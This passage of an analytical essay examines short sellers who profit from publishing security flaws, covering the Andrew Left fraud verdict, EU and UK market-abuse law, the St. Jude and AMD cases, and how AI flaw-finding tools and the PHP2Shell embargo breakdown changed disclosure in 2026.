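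Carson Block of Muddy Waters says Judge Virginia Phillips told the jury to consider whether Left should have disclosed that he intended to close his positions. Block thinks this was a mistake. He traces the instruction to *Omnicare*, the Supreme Court case about opinions in share-offering documents, and says Citron was not selling its own shares, had filed no such document, and owed no special duty to its Twitter followers.

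I find this objection only partly convincing. *Omnicare* concerned a different kind of speaker, but Rule 10b-5 bans half-truths by anyone, and in 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie v. Moab* that half-truths violate the rule while pure silence does not. Judges had applied the half-truth rule to commentators before Left's trial. Fenwick cites *SEC v. Gallagher* (2023), in which a New York court held that someone who publicly recommends shares must tell the whole truth about a present intention to trade the other way. Jonathan Stempel reported for Reuters that in April 2025 the judge in the SEC's separate civil suit against Left accepted much the same theory. She thought it too early to weigh Left's disclaimers, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Short Seller Loses Bid to Toss SEC Fraud Case* (2025).

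Block's better argument is that a target price is a claim about what a share is worth, and that experienced investors know activist short sellers often cover quickly. If most readers understand that, announcing a short position does not imply that the seller will keep it. Less experienced followers may well think it does, and prosecutors said that Left chose companies popular with them.

### The new disclaimers

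Short sellers began to change their disclaimers after Left's indictment. Muddy Waters used to say it intended to begin covering "a substantial majority" of its short position after publishing a report. It has since added "possibly all", and Block calls the new wording the "Left Disclosure" as a mild protest. Kerrisdale Capital tells readers to assume that it shorted "lots and lots of the stock" just before publishing and will buy lots of it back immediately afterwards.

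The new wording directly addresses the prosecutors' complaint, but Dorsey doubts it will be enough. He came away from the trial thinking that the government simply dislikes the practice of taking a large position, publishing and exiting quickly.

### Sentence and appeal

Judge Phillips set sentencing for 31 August 2026. The maximum was 25 years in prison for the scheme and 20 for each of the other counts, though defendants often receive far less. Left said he would appeal, which he could do only after sentencing, and in late August he still intended to.

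His lawyers had already made several arguments that an appeals court could consider. According to Fenwick, they argued that he made no false statements in his research, that the First Amendment bars the government from forcing him to announce his trading plans, and that nobody lost property, because investors received the shares or money they had bargained for. The trial court rejected these arguments.

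His lawyers also asked for a mistrial over an error in the verdict, according to Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over ‘Unusual’ Courtroom Error* (2026). The jurors filled in an outdated form and convicted him of lying to a federal agent, a charge that was not part of the trial. The error does not itself show that they misjudged the other counts.

Appeals in the federal court that covers California often take more than a year, so the main legal question could stay open for some time. Other cases may also shape the answer. Two Sullivan & Cromwell lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Andrew Left Case Maps New Fraud Frontier* (2026) say Left's case is not isolated and point to another that a federal appeals court revived in October 2025.

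### What the verdict means for a true security finding

The verdict does not make it illegal to publish a real flaw while holding a short position. But a true finding is not a complete defence, because prosecutors did not have to prove that Left's research was false. The lock researcher could describe the flaw accurately and still commit fraud by lying about her position.

It is less certain how much she must volunteer. The jury heard about outright lies and hidden payments as well as quick trades, and the verdict does not show whether it convicted Left for the lies alone. The verdict also sets no precedent for other courts, although an appeals court's ruling on the half-truth instruction would.

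A security report can raise the same questions as one of Left's tweets. If a researcher says that a flaw will ruin a company and sets a target of zero while planning to cover that afternoon, prosecutors could call the report a half-truth. The same argument would apply to Viceroy's report on AMD if Viceroy covered quickly, but whether it did is not publicly known.

If CTS did hold a position in AMD, its disclaimer that it "may have" an economic interest described an actual interest as only a possible one, which is the same defect prosecutors saw in Left's disclaimer. Muddy Waters avoided this problem by stating its position in St. Jude plainly.

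The hardest case is a finder who publishes an ordinary security advisory without mentioning her short position. Under *Macquarie*, silence alone is not fraud. But if she writes that she is an independent researcher who published only to protect customers, the undisclosed short position makes that statement misleading. In Left's indictment, prosecutors similarly accused him of presenting Citron as independent while concealing its financial ties to a hedge fund.

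### The European Union

The EU has written rules on several points that American courts are still working out. The Market Abuse Regulation has applied since 2016 and covers shares traded on EU markets, wherever the trader lives. It explicitly defines market manipulation to include taking a position, using the media to voice an opinion about the shares or the company, and profiting from the effect without properly disclosing the conflict of interest at the same time.

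The regulation also requires people who publish investment recommendations to present them objectively and disclose their interests. This applies to a report that recommends selling the lockmaker's shares or estimates their value. A technical advisory that does not mention the shares, written by someone outside the investment business, may not count as a recommendation. But the manipulation rule also covers opinions about the company, so leaving out the shares would not necessarily protect a finder with a hidden position.

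EU insider-trading law is also broader, because it does not require a breach of duty. People may not trade on precise, secret information that would significantly affect the share price if they know, or ought to know, that it is inside information. That could in theory cover a flaw the researcher found herself. Her best defence is the regulation's preamble, which says that research based on publicly available data is not in itself inside information and that a trader may act on her own plan to trade. It is unclear whether taking apart a shop-bought lock counts as using publicly available data.

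A stolen finding is easier to deal with in the EU because the regulation expressly covers people who obtain inside information through criminal activity, whether or not they lied to get it.

A trader must also tell the national regulator when a net short position reaches 0.1% of a company's share capital, and the position becomes public at 0.5%. For a company worth €10 billion, those thresholds are €10 million and €50 million. Regulators can also temporarily ban new short positions. Germany's regulator did this in 2019 to protect the payments company Wirecard, and filed a criminal complaint naming journalists who had reported on the company's accounts. The journalists' reporting proved correct, and Wirecard collapsed in 2020.

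### The United Kingdom

Britain kept its own version of the Market Abuse Regulation after leaving the EU, so its rules on conflicts of interest are similar to the EU's. The Financial Conduct Authority, which enforces them, gives the example of a train passenger who sees a factory on fire and sells shares in its owner. The passenger is using public information, because anyone could have seen the fire. A flaw in a lock that anyone can buy is comparable, though finding it takes far more skill.

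British criminal law on insider dealing is narrower than the civil rules and applies mainly to people whose information comes from an inside source, such as an employee or director. Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which bans unauthorised access to computers, without a specific defence for security researchers.

England differs most from the US on defamation. A company suing there must show serious financial loss but does not have to prove that the statement was false. The publisher has to prove that it was substantially true or rely on another defence, such as publication in the public interest. A short seller who had held back technical details to protect customers might therefore need to produce them in court to defend herself.

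## Is it wrong to profit from a flaw before it is fixed?

A product's users are harmed when its maker learns of a flaw too late to fix it, or when attackers learn enough to exploit it. Profit alone does not harm them. The best argument against short-and-disclose is that a short seller usually gains most from a surprise, so she has a reason to keep the maker uninformed.

MedSec's chief executive, Justine Bone, gave the fullest defence in a 2017 talk at BruCON. She argued that makers control what happens to a privately reported flaw and pay too little for research. She also argued that outsiders deserve to know about flaws, and that market pressure changes companies when private reports do not.

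### Makers control what happens to a private report

Bone said that big technology companies, especially Microsoft, coined the term "responsible disclosure" in the early 2000s, and that the name made every other approach look irresponsible. Under this approach, finders reported flaws privately to the maker, which decided whether to act. She thought coordinated disclosure was an improvement, but said a negligent company could still use it to neglect security without customers, investors or regulators knowing.

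This is a fair description of an embargo with no end date. But a deadline takes that control away from the maker, and MedSec could have set one for St. Jude.

MedSec could also have reported the flaws to a third party. Jessy Irwin, a security specialist, told Gizmodo that a report to the US Computer Emergency Response Team could have led to government advisories and FDA warnings that St. Jude could not ignore. Joshua Corman, the founder of I Am The Cavalry, asked in CIO's *Medical device security ignites an ethics firestorm* why MedSec had not worked through the FDA on flaws in a product implanted in a person's chest.

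MedSec replied that it had told the FDA before publishing, but telling the FDA is not the same as letting it arrange a fix first. Corman told The Security Ledger that if MedSec's goal was safety, its execution was poor, and that if the goal was profit, "it may come at the cost of safety".

Bone's reason for bypassing St. Jude was that the company had not fixed flaws reported in 2013. If that is true, it is a serious reason, because it bears on whether a private report would have worked. Muddy Waters gave a weaker reason. According to CenterWatch's *St. Jude cybersecurity vulnerabilities spark medical device hacking debate*, the firm said that notice would have given St. Jude a chance to prepare its "messaging". This is weaker because a well-prepared press statement threatens a short seller's profit far more than it threatens patients.

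### Makers pay too little for research

Bone argued that the custom of reporting flaws privately had kept the market for security research small and its prices low. CTS Labs, which found the AMD flaws, made the same complaint and gave figures. According to Bloomberg's *How Short Sellers Built A Business On Security Bugs* (2018), CTS's six employees worked full time for a year on AMD. Bounties then ranged from a few hundred dollars to about $100,000, and AMD offered none. A $100,000 bounty would have been less than $17,000 per employee.

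CTS told Bloomberg that it had shared its AMD research with short sellers, though not with Viceroy. This makes it much more likely that the AMD case was short-and-disclose. CTS defended the practice as better than selling flaws to people who would use them to hack or spy. Some private buyers pay $1 million or more for a major flaw, and black-market brokers pay even more.

The comparison is sound, but it defends only a finder who would otherwise have sold to a spy. A short seller publishes the flaw, after which the maker will probably fix it, whereas a spy wants it to stay open. If the finder would otherwise have reported the flaw to the maker, short selling leaves customers worse off. Low pay may be a good reason to charge makers more or to work on something else, but customers did not set that pay, and it is hard to see why they should bear the risk.

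Other critics worried about the harm to researchers who never trade. Rosenzweig thought the St. Jude deal made researchers look greedy and opportunistic. Alex Stamos, then Facebook's security chief, tweeted during the AMD affair that research driven by short selling "is going to end in tears", according to TechPowerUp. He hoped this would mean lost money rather than naive researchers going to prison.

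Robert Graham, in Errata Security's *Notes on that StJude/MuddyWatters/MedSec thing* (2016), expected device makers to respond by lobbying for laws against security research. He didn't think this made the trade wrong, because a bad reaction to an act doesn't make the act unethical.

The worst of these fears have not come true so far. MedSec spent about 17 months as a defendant in St. Jude's lawsuit, but no researcher is publicly known to have gone to prison over either case. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research.

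### Outsiders deserve to know

Bone compared security researchers with financial analysts, because a researcher can judge a company's health from its software as an analyst does from its accounts. Andrea Matwyshyn, then a law professor at Northeastern University, saw the St. Jude trade coming for a similar reason. She notes in Stanford CIS's *Unusual stock move shakes up cyber community* that the SEC had called for more openness about security risks, and that she had spent years talking to investors who wanted to take security into account. "I wouldn't say it's good," she said. "I would say it's inevitable." These pressures explain why somebody tried the trade but do not justify it.

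The idea that investors deserve to know about a flaw also counts against the short seller. Whoever buys her borrowed shares the day before publication is an investor too, and she sells to him without telling him what she knows. A defender could reply that he would have bought from somebody else that day anyway, and that nobody would have looked for the flaw without the prospect of profit. That is a reasonable reply, but it relies on the research being useful rather than on investors' right to know.

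Customers have a stronger claim. Yaron Luk-Zilberman of CTS asked Bloomberg's readers to imagine researchers who discover that a drug is poisonous but must tell only the drug company and wait 90 days before warning the public. The comparison is persuasive because patients who hear the news can stop taking the drug.

Customers with a flawed product often have no such choice. PortSwigger's *What the fuzz* notes that CTS's website gave AMD's customers no advice on protecting themselves. A heart patient could not stop using a St. Jude implant. MedSec's partial answer, reported in Techdirt's *Security Startup MedSec Shorts St. Jude Medical Stock*, was that St. Jude could protect patients fairly quickly by having doctors reprogram the implants.

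A frightening warning can also lead people to do the wrong thing. Rosenzweig complained that the St. Jude report played up the danger of the implants without examining their benefits. Secure Medicine's *Hospitals need better cybersecurity, not more fear* argues that nobody should report flaws in a way that makes people decide from fear instead of medical evidence. Nayak's advice to unplug the home monitor is an example.

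### Market pressure works where private reports fail

Bone conceded that one flaw probably won't change how a company behaves. But she said the market can learn from a flaw, and "the market will influence company behavior".

Private reports do fail. Nate Paul, a security researcher with diabetes who had hacked insulin pumps, told Bloomberg's *The New Short* that the vast majority of his private reports had not led to the action he thought necessary. Graham argued that companies would never fix anything if they knew that ethical researchers would never publish an unfixed flaw.

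It is hard to show that short selling gets flaws fixed sooner. Patrick Wardle of the security firm Synack told Threatpost that the publicity would probably make St. Jude fix its devices faster, and that for a patient with a vulnerable implant the ends justified the means. But the first fix took more than four months, and The Christian Science Monitor quotes an explanation that attributes the delay partly to the hostility and the involvement of lawyers.

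Market pressure also works only if the share price falls enough to worry managers, and the average fall after a flaw becomes public is only about 0.6%. Josh Shaul of the internet company Akamai said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Is Wall Street bad for cybersecurity?* that he had seen many companies' shares rise after serious flaws in their products became public. Gunter Ollmann of the security firm Vectra Networks thought the trade could be lucrative against only a "very narrow range" of companies. If he is right, the trade poses little threat to most makers.

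After the St. Jude report, Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts, who advise on the security of medical devices, told Bloomberg that they had received more than 40 inquiries from investors within about a week, but none from device makers or hospitals asking for help. Other makers may have turned to their own staff, but investors clearly saw a chance to profit much sooner than makers saw that their own devices might be at risk.

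### Does the profit pay for harm?

Mitts and Talley raise a different objection, about the cost to society of paying people to expose flaws. They think trading on a security flaw is no worse than other trading on private knowledge in three respects. Both kinds of trading move prices towards the truth sooner, let people who know more profit at the expense of people who know less, and can make others reluctant to trade if there is too much of it.

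Mitts and Talley distinguish trading on a security flaw from trading on ordinary research by where the news comes from. If an investor counts the lorries leaving a factory and works out that sales are falling, the company would have suffered the damage anyway. A security flaw, however, might have gone unnoticed for years if nobody had looked for it, and once it is public, less skilled attackers can use it too. Mitts and Talley conclude that exposing a flaw is much like harming the company, so a trader who pays the finder is subsidising the harm.

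Companies would probably respond by spending more on defence, such as internal hacking teams and larger bug bounties. If attackers target the weakest company in an industry, each company has to keep outspending the others to avoid being the weakest, and much of the money does no good overall.

This objection applies mainly to finders and traders who work together. A trader who learns of a flaw independently has not paid anyone to find it, and her trading may alert the company by moving the share price.

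The argument depends on several conditions, the most important being that attackers would probably not have found the flaw on their own. Suppose they have a 2% chance of finding it each year, and the product stays in use for ten years. If the finder says nothing, the chance that attackers find it in that time is about 18%. If she publishes it at once, the maker takes six months to fix it, and the publicity raises the attackers' chance to 10% over those months, publication has made customers safer. But if the attackers' chance was only 0.5% a year, they would have had about a 5% chance of finding it over the ten years, and publication has made customers less safe.

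Nobody knows these numbers for a real product. Ilia Luk-Zilberman, CTS's technology chief, wrote that he found it hard to believe that only his six-person group knew of AMD's flaws. He had an interest in thinking so, but St. Jude's outside reviewer had found one of the company's flaws two years before Muddy Waters published. Flaws that a small team can find are probably not as well hidden as the argument requires.

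The argument also depends on the harm coming from publication. Bug bounties pay people to find flaws that might otherwise have stayed hidden, and few people object because the maker can fix the flaws before anyone else learns of them. So the subsidy is harmful only if the trader pays for early publication as well as discovery.

Mitts and Talley say the St. Jude report included step-by-step instructions for exploiting the implants. Graham, who reads such reports for a living, found too little detail in it to assign the flaws standard catalogue numbers. The report probably helped attackers less than Mitts and Talley suggest, although Corman thought a skilled reader might learn enough from it.

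Finally, the argument requires the extra spending on defence to be wasteful. Spending that only diverted attackers to a competitor would be. But a company that hires people to find its own flaws also protects its customers, who bear much of the losses from an attack. Companies that don't bear those losses have a reason to spend too little, so pushing them to spend more could help.

### Which act does the harm?

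People debating St. Jude and AMD often treat three acts as one: having a financial stake, not telling the maker about the flaw, and publishing details that help attackers. To separate these acts, each pair of invented cases below involves the same flaw in a smart lock and two researchers who differ in only one act.

Two researchers report the same flaw in a lock to its maker, wait 90 days and publish identical advisories on the same day. One has shorted the maker's shares. The lock's owners are equally safe with or without the short position, and shareholders lose about the same amount, because the same news reaches the market on the same day.

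So the short seller's stake does no direct harm, though it may change what she does next and whether people believe her. In Secure Medicine (2016), Wenyuan Xu, a security expert at the University of Michigan, compared MedSec's position to a used car dealer's. Graham disagreed, arguing that enemies are more honest than friends because a maker's hired consultants feel pressure to find its product secure. Both have a point, since a short seller will look hard for flaws but also has a reason to exaggerate how much they matter.

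Some people object to the stake itself. Mark Lanterman, of a computer forensics firm, told The Christian Science Monitor that Muddy Waters was holding a share price "hostage". The comparison is poor because Muddy Waters offered St. Jude no way to buy its silence. Roberts recalled a better one, the Pentagon's plan after the attacks of 11 September 2001 for a market in which people could bet on terrorist attacks. Public revulsion stopped the plan, with good reason, since someone who has bet on an attack gains if it happens. A short seller would probably also gain if burglars used the lock's flaw while her position was open.

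**Keeping the maker uninformed.** Both researchers now have short positions, and both publish the same warning, without technical detail, on 1 June. One told the lockmaker about the flaw on 1 March, and the other told nobody. The lockmaker needs 80 days to fix it. In the first case, owners get the fix on 20 May, before the warning alerts burglars. In the second, they get it on 20 August, so they use a faulty lock for 92 days longer, and for 80 of those days burglars know that it has a flaw.

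The harm is clearest in this pair. If attackers have a 2% chance of finding a flaw each year, as assumed earlier, a private report that leads to a fix within six months carries a risk of about 1%. If the maker ignores the report and the finder publishes after 90 days, the total risk is about 10.5%, barely more than the 10% from publishing at once. A private report with a deadline is therefore safer on average than publishing at once, even if only one maker in ten acts on it. This largely answers Bone's complaint that makers ignore private reports.

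MedSec approached Muddy Waters about three months before publication, which is roughly the length of a standard embargo. If MedSec had told St. Jude then, the company could have spent that time working on a fix, and the report could still have come out on the same day. But St. Jude might then have had a fix to announce, and its share price might not have fallen. Bloomberg describes the same problem at CTS, whose business would not work if it gave makers time to fix flaws before publication. A hypothetical case can separate the short position from the decision not to warn the maker, but in practice the position is often the reason for that decision.

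A financial stake may also steer finders towards flaws that are bad for customers. Bone told her audience that problems that are hard to fix affect the market more. Customers also wait longest for fixes to those problems.

**Publishing details.** Neither researcher has a short position this time, and both told the lockmaker, which did nothing for 90 days. One then publishes a warning, and the other a working method for opening the lock. Any burglar who can follow instructions can use the method that evening, but a burglar who has only the warning must work out a method himself. A warning can still prompt people to look for the flaw. Dark Reading's *MedSec/Muddy Waters & The Future Of IoT Security* reported that used St. Jude monitors were selling quickly on eBay after the Muddy Waters report, though the buyers may have been researchers.

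Technical details also let other people check the claim. Graham thought Muddy Waters should have published more of them, because withholding them left the firm free to exaggerate. But a financial stake may make customers safer in this respect, since a short seller needs investors to believe that a product is unsafe and doesn't need attackers to be able to exploit it. Both Muddy Waters and CTS held back technical details that researchers who practise full disclosure, usually without any financial stake, would have published.

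### The comparison with accounting fraud

Muddy Waters became known for finding companies with false accounts, shorting their shares and publishing the evidence. Many people think this work is useful, even though the firm profits from it. Graham argued that if profiting from exposing fraud is acceptable, profiting from exposing bad security should be too, because investors in bad companies ought to lose money.

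In both activities, an outsider hoping to profit does expensive research that the company would prefer nobody did, and other investors learn something true about what the shares are worth. If the only question were whether someone may profit from bad news about a company, these similarities would settle it.

The comparison with exposing fraud is weak because the two kinds of disclosure affect other people differently. If a short seller reports that a company has invented half its sales, nobody can use the report to steal from the company's customers. The news may still hurt innocent people, since employees may lose their jobs and a bank's depositors may panic, but most of that damage was already on its way because the money was missing. News of an unfixed flaw in a lock increases the danger to the people who rely on it. Luk-Zilberman's drug comparison has the same weakness, because a drug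 does not become more poisonous when people hear about it.

Advance notice also does more good when the problem is a security flaw than when it is fraud. If the short seller warns a company that she has found its false accounts, the managers can destroy documents, invent better ones or move the money, so secrecy protects the people she is trying to help. If she warns a lockmaker about a flaw, its engineers can start on a fix, so secrecy leaves the lock's owners at risk and mainly protects her trade. Fraud is also deliberate, whereas almost every product has security flaws, including those of careful companies. Graham's view that the losers deserve their losses therefore fits a fraudulent company much better than one that made an ordinary mistake.

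The comparison works better for a company that knows about a serious flaw and hides it. Such a company has deceived its customers, and may use advance notice to prepare a denial instead of a fix. St. Jude partly fits, given its 2014 review and flat denial. Graham wrote that the company's dishonest response retroactively justified publication.

But the 2014 review could not have guided MedSec's decision to stay silent, because it came to light only through the FDA's warning letter, nearly eight months after Muddy Waters published. MedSec was relying on how St. Jude had handled other people's reports. A finder who wants to know whether a company will fix a flaw or hide it can report the flaw, set a deadline and see what the company does.

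## What has AI changed about finding, fixing and disclosing flaws?

A private report with a deadline protects customers if the maker can fix the flaw in time and nobody else finds it first. Both conditions became less reliable in 2026. AI systems now find flaws faster than people can check and repair them, and separate teams using AI have found the same flaw within weeks or months of each other. Embargoes also failed several times that autumn, most seriously for flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web uses.

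### Finding became cheap

OpenSSL, a free encryption library, protects at least two thirds of internet traffic by industry estimates, and security researchers have examined it for decades. On 27 January 2026 the project released fixes for 12 flaws, all of which the startup AISLE had found with an AI system. AISLE's *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026) dates three of the flaws to 1998–2000. OpenSSL rated ten of the 12 low in severity, one moderate and one high. Flaws rated high or worse had previously turned up in OpenSSL less than once a year.

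AISLE was describing its own product, but OpenSSL's maintainers, who reject many reports, decided which ones counted as security flaws. People at AISLE chose the targets and reviewed the results by hand. One reader replied that, reportedly, none of the 12 flaws affected BoringSSL, Google's version of OpenSSL. OpenSSL may therefore have been an easier target than its reputation suggests.

General-purpose models improved just as quickly. On CyberGym, an academic test of flaw-finding, language models found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

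On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude Mythos Preview model to find and help fix flaws in important software. Anthropic said it had already identified thousands of serious flaws. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then credited Mythos Preview with 271 bugs for a single release, 180 of them high-severity.

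Notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview, according to *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) from the research group Epoch AI. The timing doesn't prove that Mythos Preview caused the jump, since other companies' models were also improving and many organisations were searching harder.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributes to Anthropic 442 of the 93,450 entries that CVE, the standard public catalogue of flaws, had added that year, or only about 0.5%. The count could miss flaws that other companies found with Anthropic's models and published under their own names.

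Finding a flaw also takes much less skill than it used to. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how Greg Otto, a reporter at the security news site CyberScoop with no coding experience, used two free AI models to find a real flaw in six hours. The flaw was in an add-on for WordPress, a program for building websites, and the add-on was installed on more than 40,000 sites. The models' output showed him where to look and explained terms he had never met. He reported the flaw to a third party, which confirmed it within 24 hours.

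Otto's result is evidence about ordinary flaws, not the hardest ones, because a WordPress add-on gets far less scrutiny than OpenSSL. But he reasons that if he can do this, thousands of others can too, and that some of them "mean harm".

### Finding, proving and exploiting are separate products

Pesoli and colleagues use the word "bugonomics" for the economics of finding, proving and fixing flaws. They object to counting everything an AI system produces as a "bug", because these outputs differ in cost and in who wants them. A candidate report is only a suspicion that a flaw exists. A confirmed flaw is one that the software's maintainers accept as real. Showing that an attacker could exploit the flaw takes more work, and so does writing a fix that is safe to release.

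Their model adds up the spending at each stage and divides by the number of useful results:

Cost per confirmed flaw = (G + V) / (N × s)

G is the cost of generating candidate reports, V is the cost of checking them, N is the number of candidates, and s is the share that are real security flaws.

Suppose a team generates 1,000 candidate flaws, and each one takes a model run that reads 2 million tokens (short pieces of text) and writes 200,000. Pesoli and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, so each run costs $15. A specialist then spends two hours on each candidate at $100 an hour, and a fifth of the candidates are real.

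The team could spend ten hours on each of the 200 genuine flaws testing whether an attacker could use it, and show that an attacker could use a quarter of them. Or it could spend five hours preparing a fix for each flaw, which the maintainers would need another ten hours to review. All the figures except the token prices are invented.

| Product | What the cost includes | Number produced | Cost of each |
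|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate report | Model | 1,000 | $15 |
| Confirmed flaw | Model, checking | 200 | $1,075 |
| Flaw proved exploitable | Model, checking, proof | 50 | $8,300 |
| Accepted fix | Model, checking, preparing the fix, maintainers' review | 200 | $2,575 |

Even if the model were free, an accepted fix would still cost $2,500. Cutting that cost means saving people's time, which AI has begun to do. For five of the 12 OpenSSL flaws, the maintainers accepted a fix that AISLE's system had written. But a person still has to approve any change to software that millions of people use, and that person has more to read as candidates become cheaper to produce.

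A reliable exploit is a different product from a candidate flaw. In 2024 the exploit broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for a way into iPhones and up to $3 million for one into the Chrome browser. At those prices, buyers expect a secret, reliable exploit that works on well-defended devices, which usually requires combining several flaws. Pesoli and colleagues argue that price also depends on the product's usefulness and scarcity, the legal risk, and whether the buyer has an easier way in. A large supply of cheap candidate flaws therefore does not necessarily make such exploits cheap.

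Attackers often have an easier way in than exploiting a flaw. In Verizon's 2025 survey of breaches, which Pesoli and colleagues cite, intruders got in by exploiting a flaw in 20% of cases and by misusing passwords and other credentials in 22%. As far as VulnCheck knows, attackers have used only two of Anthropic's 442 catalogued flaws. This is mildly reassuring, but the count includes only detected attacks, and Anthropic reports flaws to maintainers first, so it is little guide to the flaws that a hostile finder keeps secret.

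The gap between finding a flaw and developing an exploit for it will probably narrow. By the time Pesoli and colleagues were writing in May, Anthropic had already shown Mythos Preview developing exploits without human help.

### Fixes fell behind

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it said over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. The latest figures are better, though how much better depends on what one counts.

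Anthropic's dashboard (2026) shows that by 2 November the company had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, about 12%. In May it had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, about 6%. The share of flaws with a known patch doubled, but the number without one roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

These totals leave out everything that Anthropic has not yet reported. By November Claude had produced 37,966 candidates, and the 629 patches equal 1.7% of that number. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw, before anyone has checked it. Some candidates are mistakes or repeats, so the 1.7% figure exaggerates the backlog of real flaws.

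VulnCheck, a company that sells information about flaws, takes the harshest view, but it relies on Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings that lags behind the dashboard. Patrick Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's analysis, counted only 217 fixes in the ledger, only 15 of them new since September. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had recorded 202 fixes in the ledger in September, when the dashboard already showed 421. By the dashboard's count, maintainers fixed about 208 more flaws over the two months in which the ledger added 15.

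At 208 fixes every eight weeks, maintainers would need more than three years to clear the 4,458 flaws still waiting, even if no new reports arrived. The real wait could be shorter, because Anthropic may not hear of every patch and many of the reports are recent.

Work piles up both before and after a flaw is reported. A person checks each flaw before Anthropic reports it, and by October people had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Maintainers, many of them volunteers or very small teams, then have to deal with the reports. In October Anthropic opened OSS Scanner, a free scanning service that sends findings, without human review, to projects that ask for them.

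The service speeds up reporting by moving the checking to the maintainers. Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 34 reports that are now public. Its maintainers decided that 19 were not security flaws and confirmed six as low severity. The other nine were still waiting in November. These results are hard to reconcile with the 94.2% true-positive rate that Anthropic gives for its findings. Part of the difference may be that outside security firms check the findings behind that rate. A maintainer may also agree that a bug is real but not consider it a security problem.

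Curl had already received worse reports. In January it ended its bug bounty, which had paid over $90,000 for 81 flaws since 2019. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had complained in 2025 that about a fifth of submissions were AI-generated junk and only 5% described real flaws. But AISLE's AI system found five flaws in curl over the same period, and Stenberg credited such tools with helping to fix several hundred bugs. So a maintainer who ignores AI reports to save time will miss real flaws.

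Large companies cope better with the number of flaws being found. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, using a system that ran tests, removed duplicates and tracked each bug through to release. Few open-source projects have a similar system. In October, Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic had reorganised Glasswing into tiers of access so that more defenders could use its models. That will produce more findings, but the experts Todd consulted still saw fixing as the bottleneck.

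Some of the backlog will soon become public. In November, Anthropic said it had not yet published some high- and critical-severity flaws that it had reported more than 90 days earlier, although its own deadline had passed. It gave the maintainers 30 more days and will begin publishing the reports in January 2027, so some users could learn of a serious flaw before a fix exists.

### PHP2Shell

PHP2Shell is the nickname for two critical flaws in PHP that could let an outsider run programs on a web server without a password. According to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026), the PHP Foundation, which funds work on the language, found one of them in 2024, but the developers could not agree on a fix, and the flaw stayed open for two years.

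In 2026 the foundation enrolled PHP in Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme, and the security firm Calif began an audit. One of the engineers who worked on the fixes said in an interview, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), that Calif soon asked for an urgent meeting because it had a working exploit.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, gives the dates of the reports in *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026). Calif reported the first flaw on 11 August, and the security company Wiz sent its own report on 24 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause on 18 September, along with further ways to attack it. Each new finder joined the embargo, as did the companies that package PHP for their customers, which needed time to prepare.

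The embargo lasted 71 days but broke down at the end. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patches were released. On 20 October the flaws' catalogue numbers leaked. The PHP team announced that fixes were coming and brought the release forward by a day, while the packagers were still working. Half an hour later Calif accidentally posted a video of its exploit.

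The next morning Chainguard, which supplies ready-made software packages, published versions of PHP containing the fix while the joint release was still more than six hours away. It had received the fix under the embargo. Publishing early was risky because an attacker can compare the old and new code to identify the flaw.

*PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* (Gooding, 2026) reports both sides of the dispute. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he had released the fix early because attackers were already using the flaws. The foundation replied that it had found no working public exploit. Both could be right, because an attacker can hold a private exploit, and Amazon had seen at least one exploitation attempt. Lorenc apologised for the extra stress on PHP's maintainers but stood by the decision.

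*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass attacks began soon after the official patches came out and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. InfoQ describes operators spending the day working out whether they used PHP at all and how to check whether the update had arrived.

Lorenc also told The Register that one of the researchers had mentioned that a PHP flaw was coming, and that his team found the same flaws that night with an AI model. Moussouris concludes that "a hint is a disclosure in skilled hands". Lorenc is describing his own company's skill, but his account fits how quickly the other finders followed one another.

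If a hint is enough for an AI model to find a flaw, publishing a warning without technical detail, as CTS Labs did with the AMD flaws in 2018, is less safe than it was then. Anyone who reads such a warning now could use a model to start searching the product for the flaw the same day.

### Other broken embargoes

In the week of the PHP leak, somebody sent reports of a batch of flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to a public mailing list instead of a private one. Kershaw (2026), in *This Week In Security*, counted this as the second broken embargo that week.

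In November a security company published a blog post about a serious flaw roughly six hours before the maker released its patch. Space Rogue (2026), in *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn't Security Research. It's Marketing Bullshit*, blamed the company's wish to be first. Space Rogue is a veteran hacker who works for Semgrep, a security firm that had also received advance notice and had been preparing protections for its customers.

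He has supported full disclosure for decades, and he accepts breaking an embargo when attackers are already using the flaw, when the maker is hiding a danger, or when the agreement has begun to harm users. But he objects to accepting early access and then publishing for attention. He argues that a company that dislikes the terms should refuse them or negotiate a different date.

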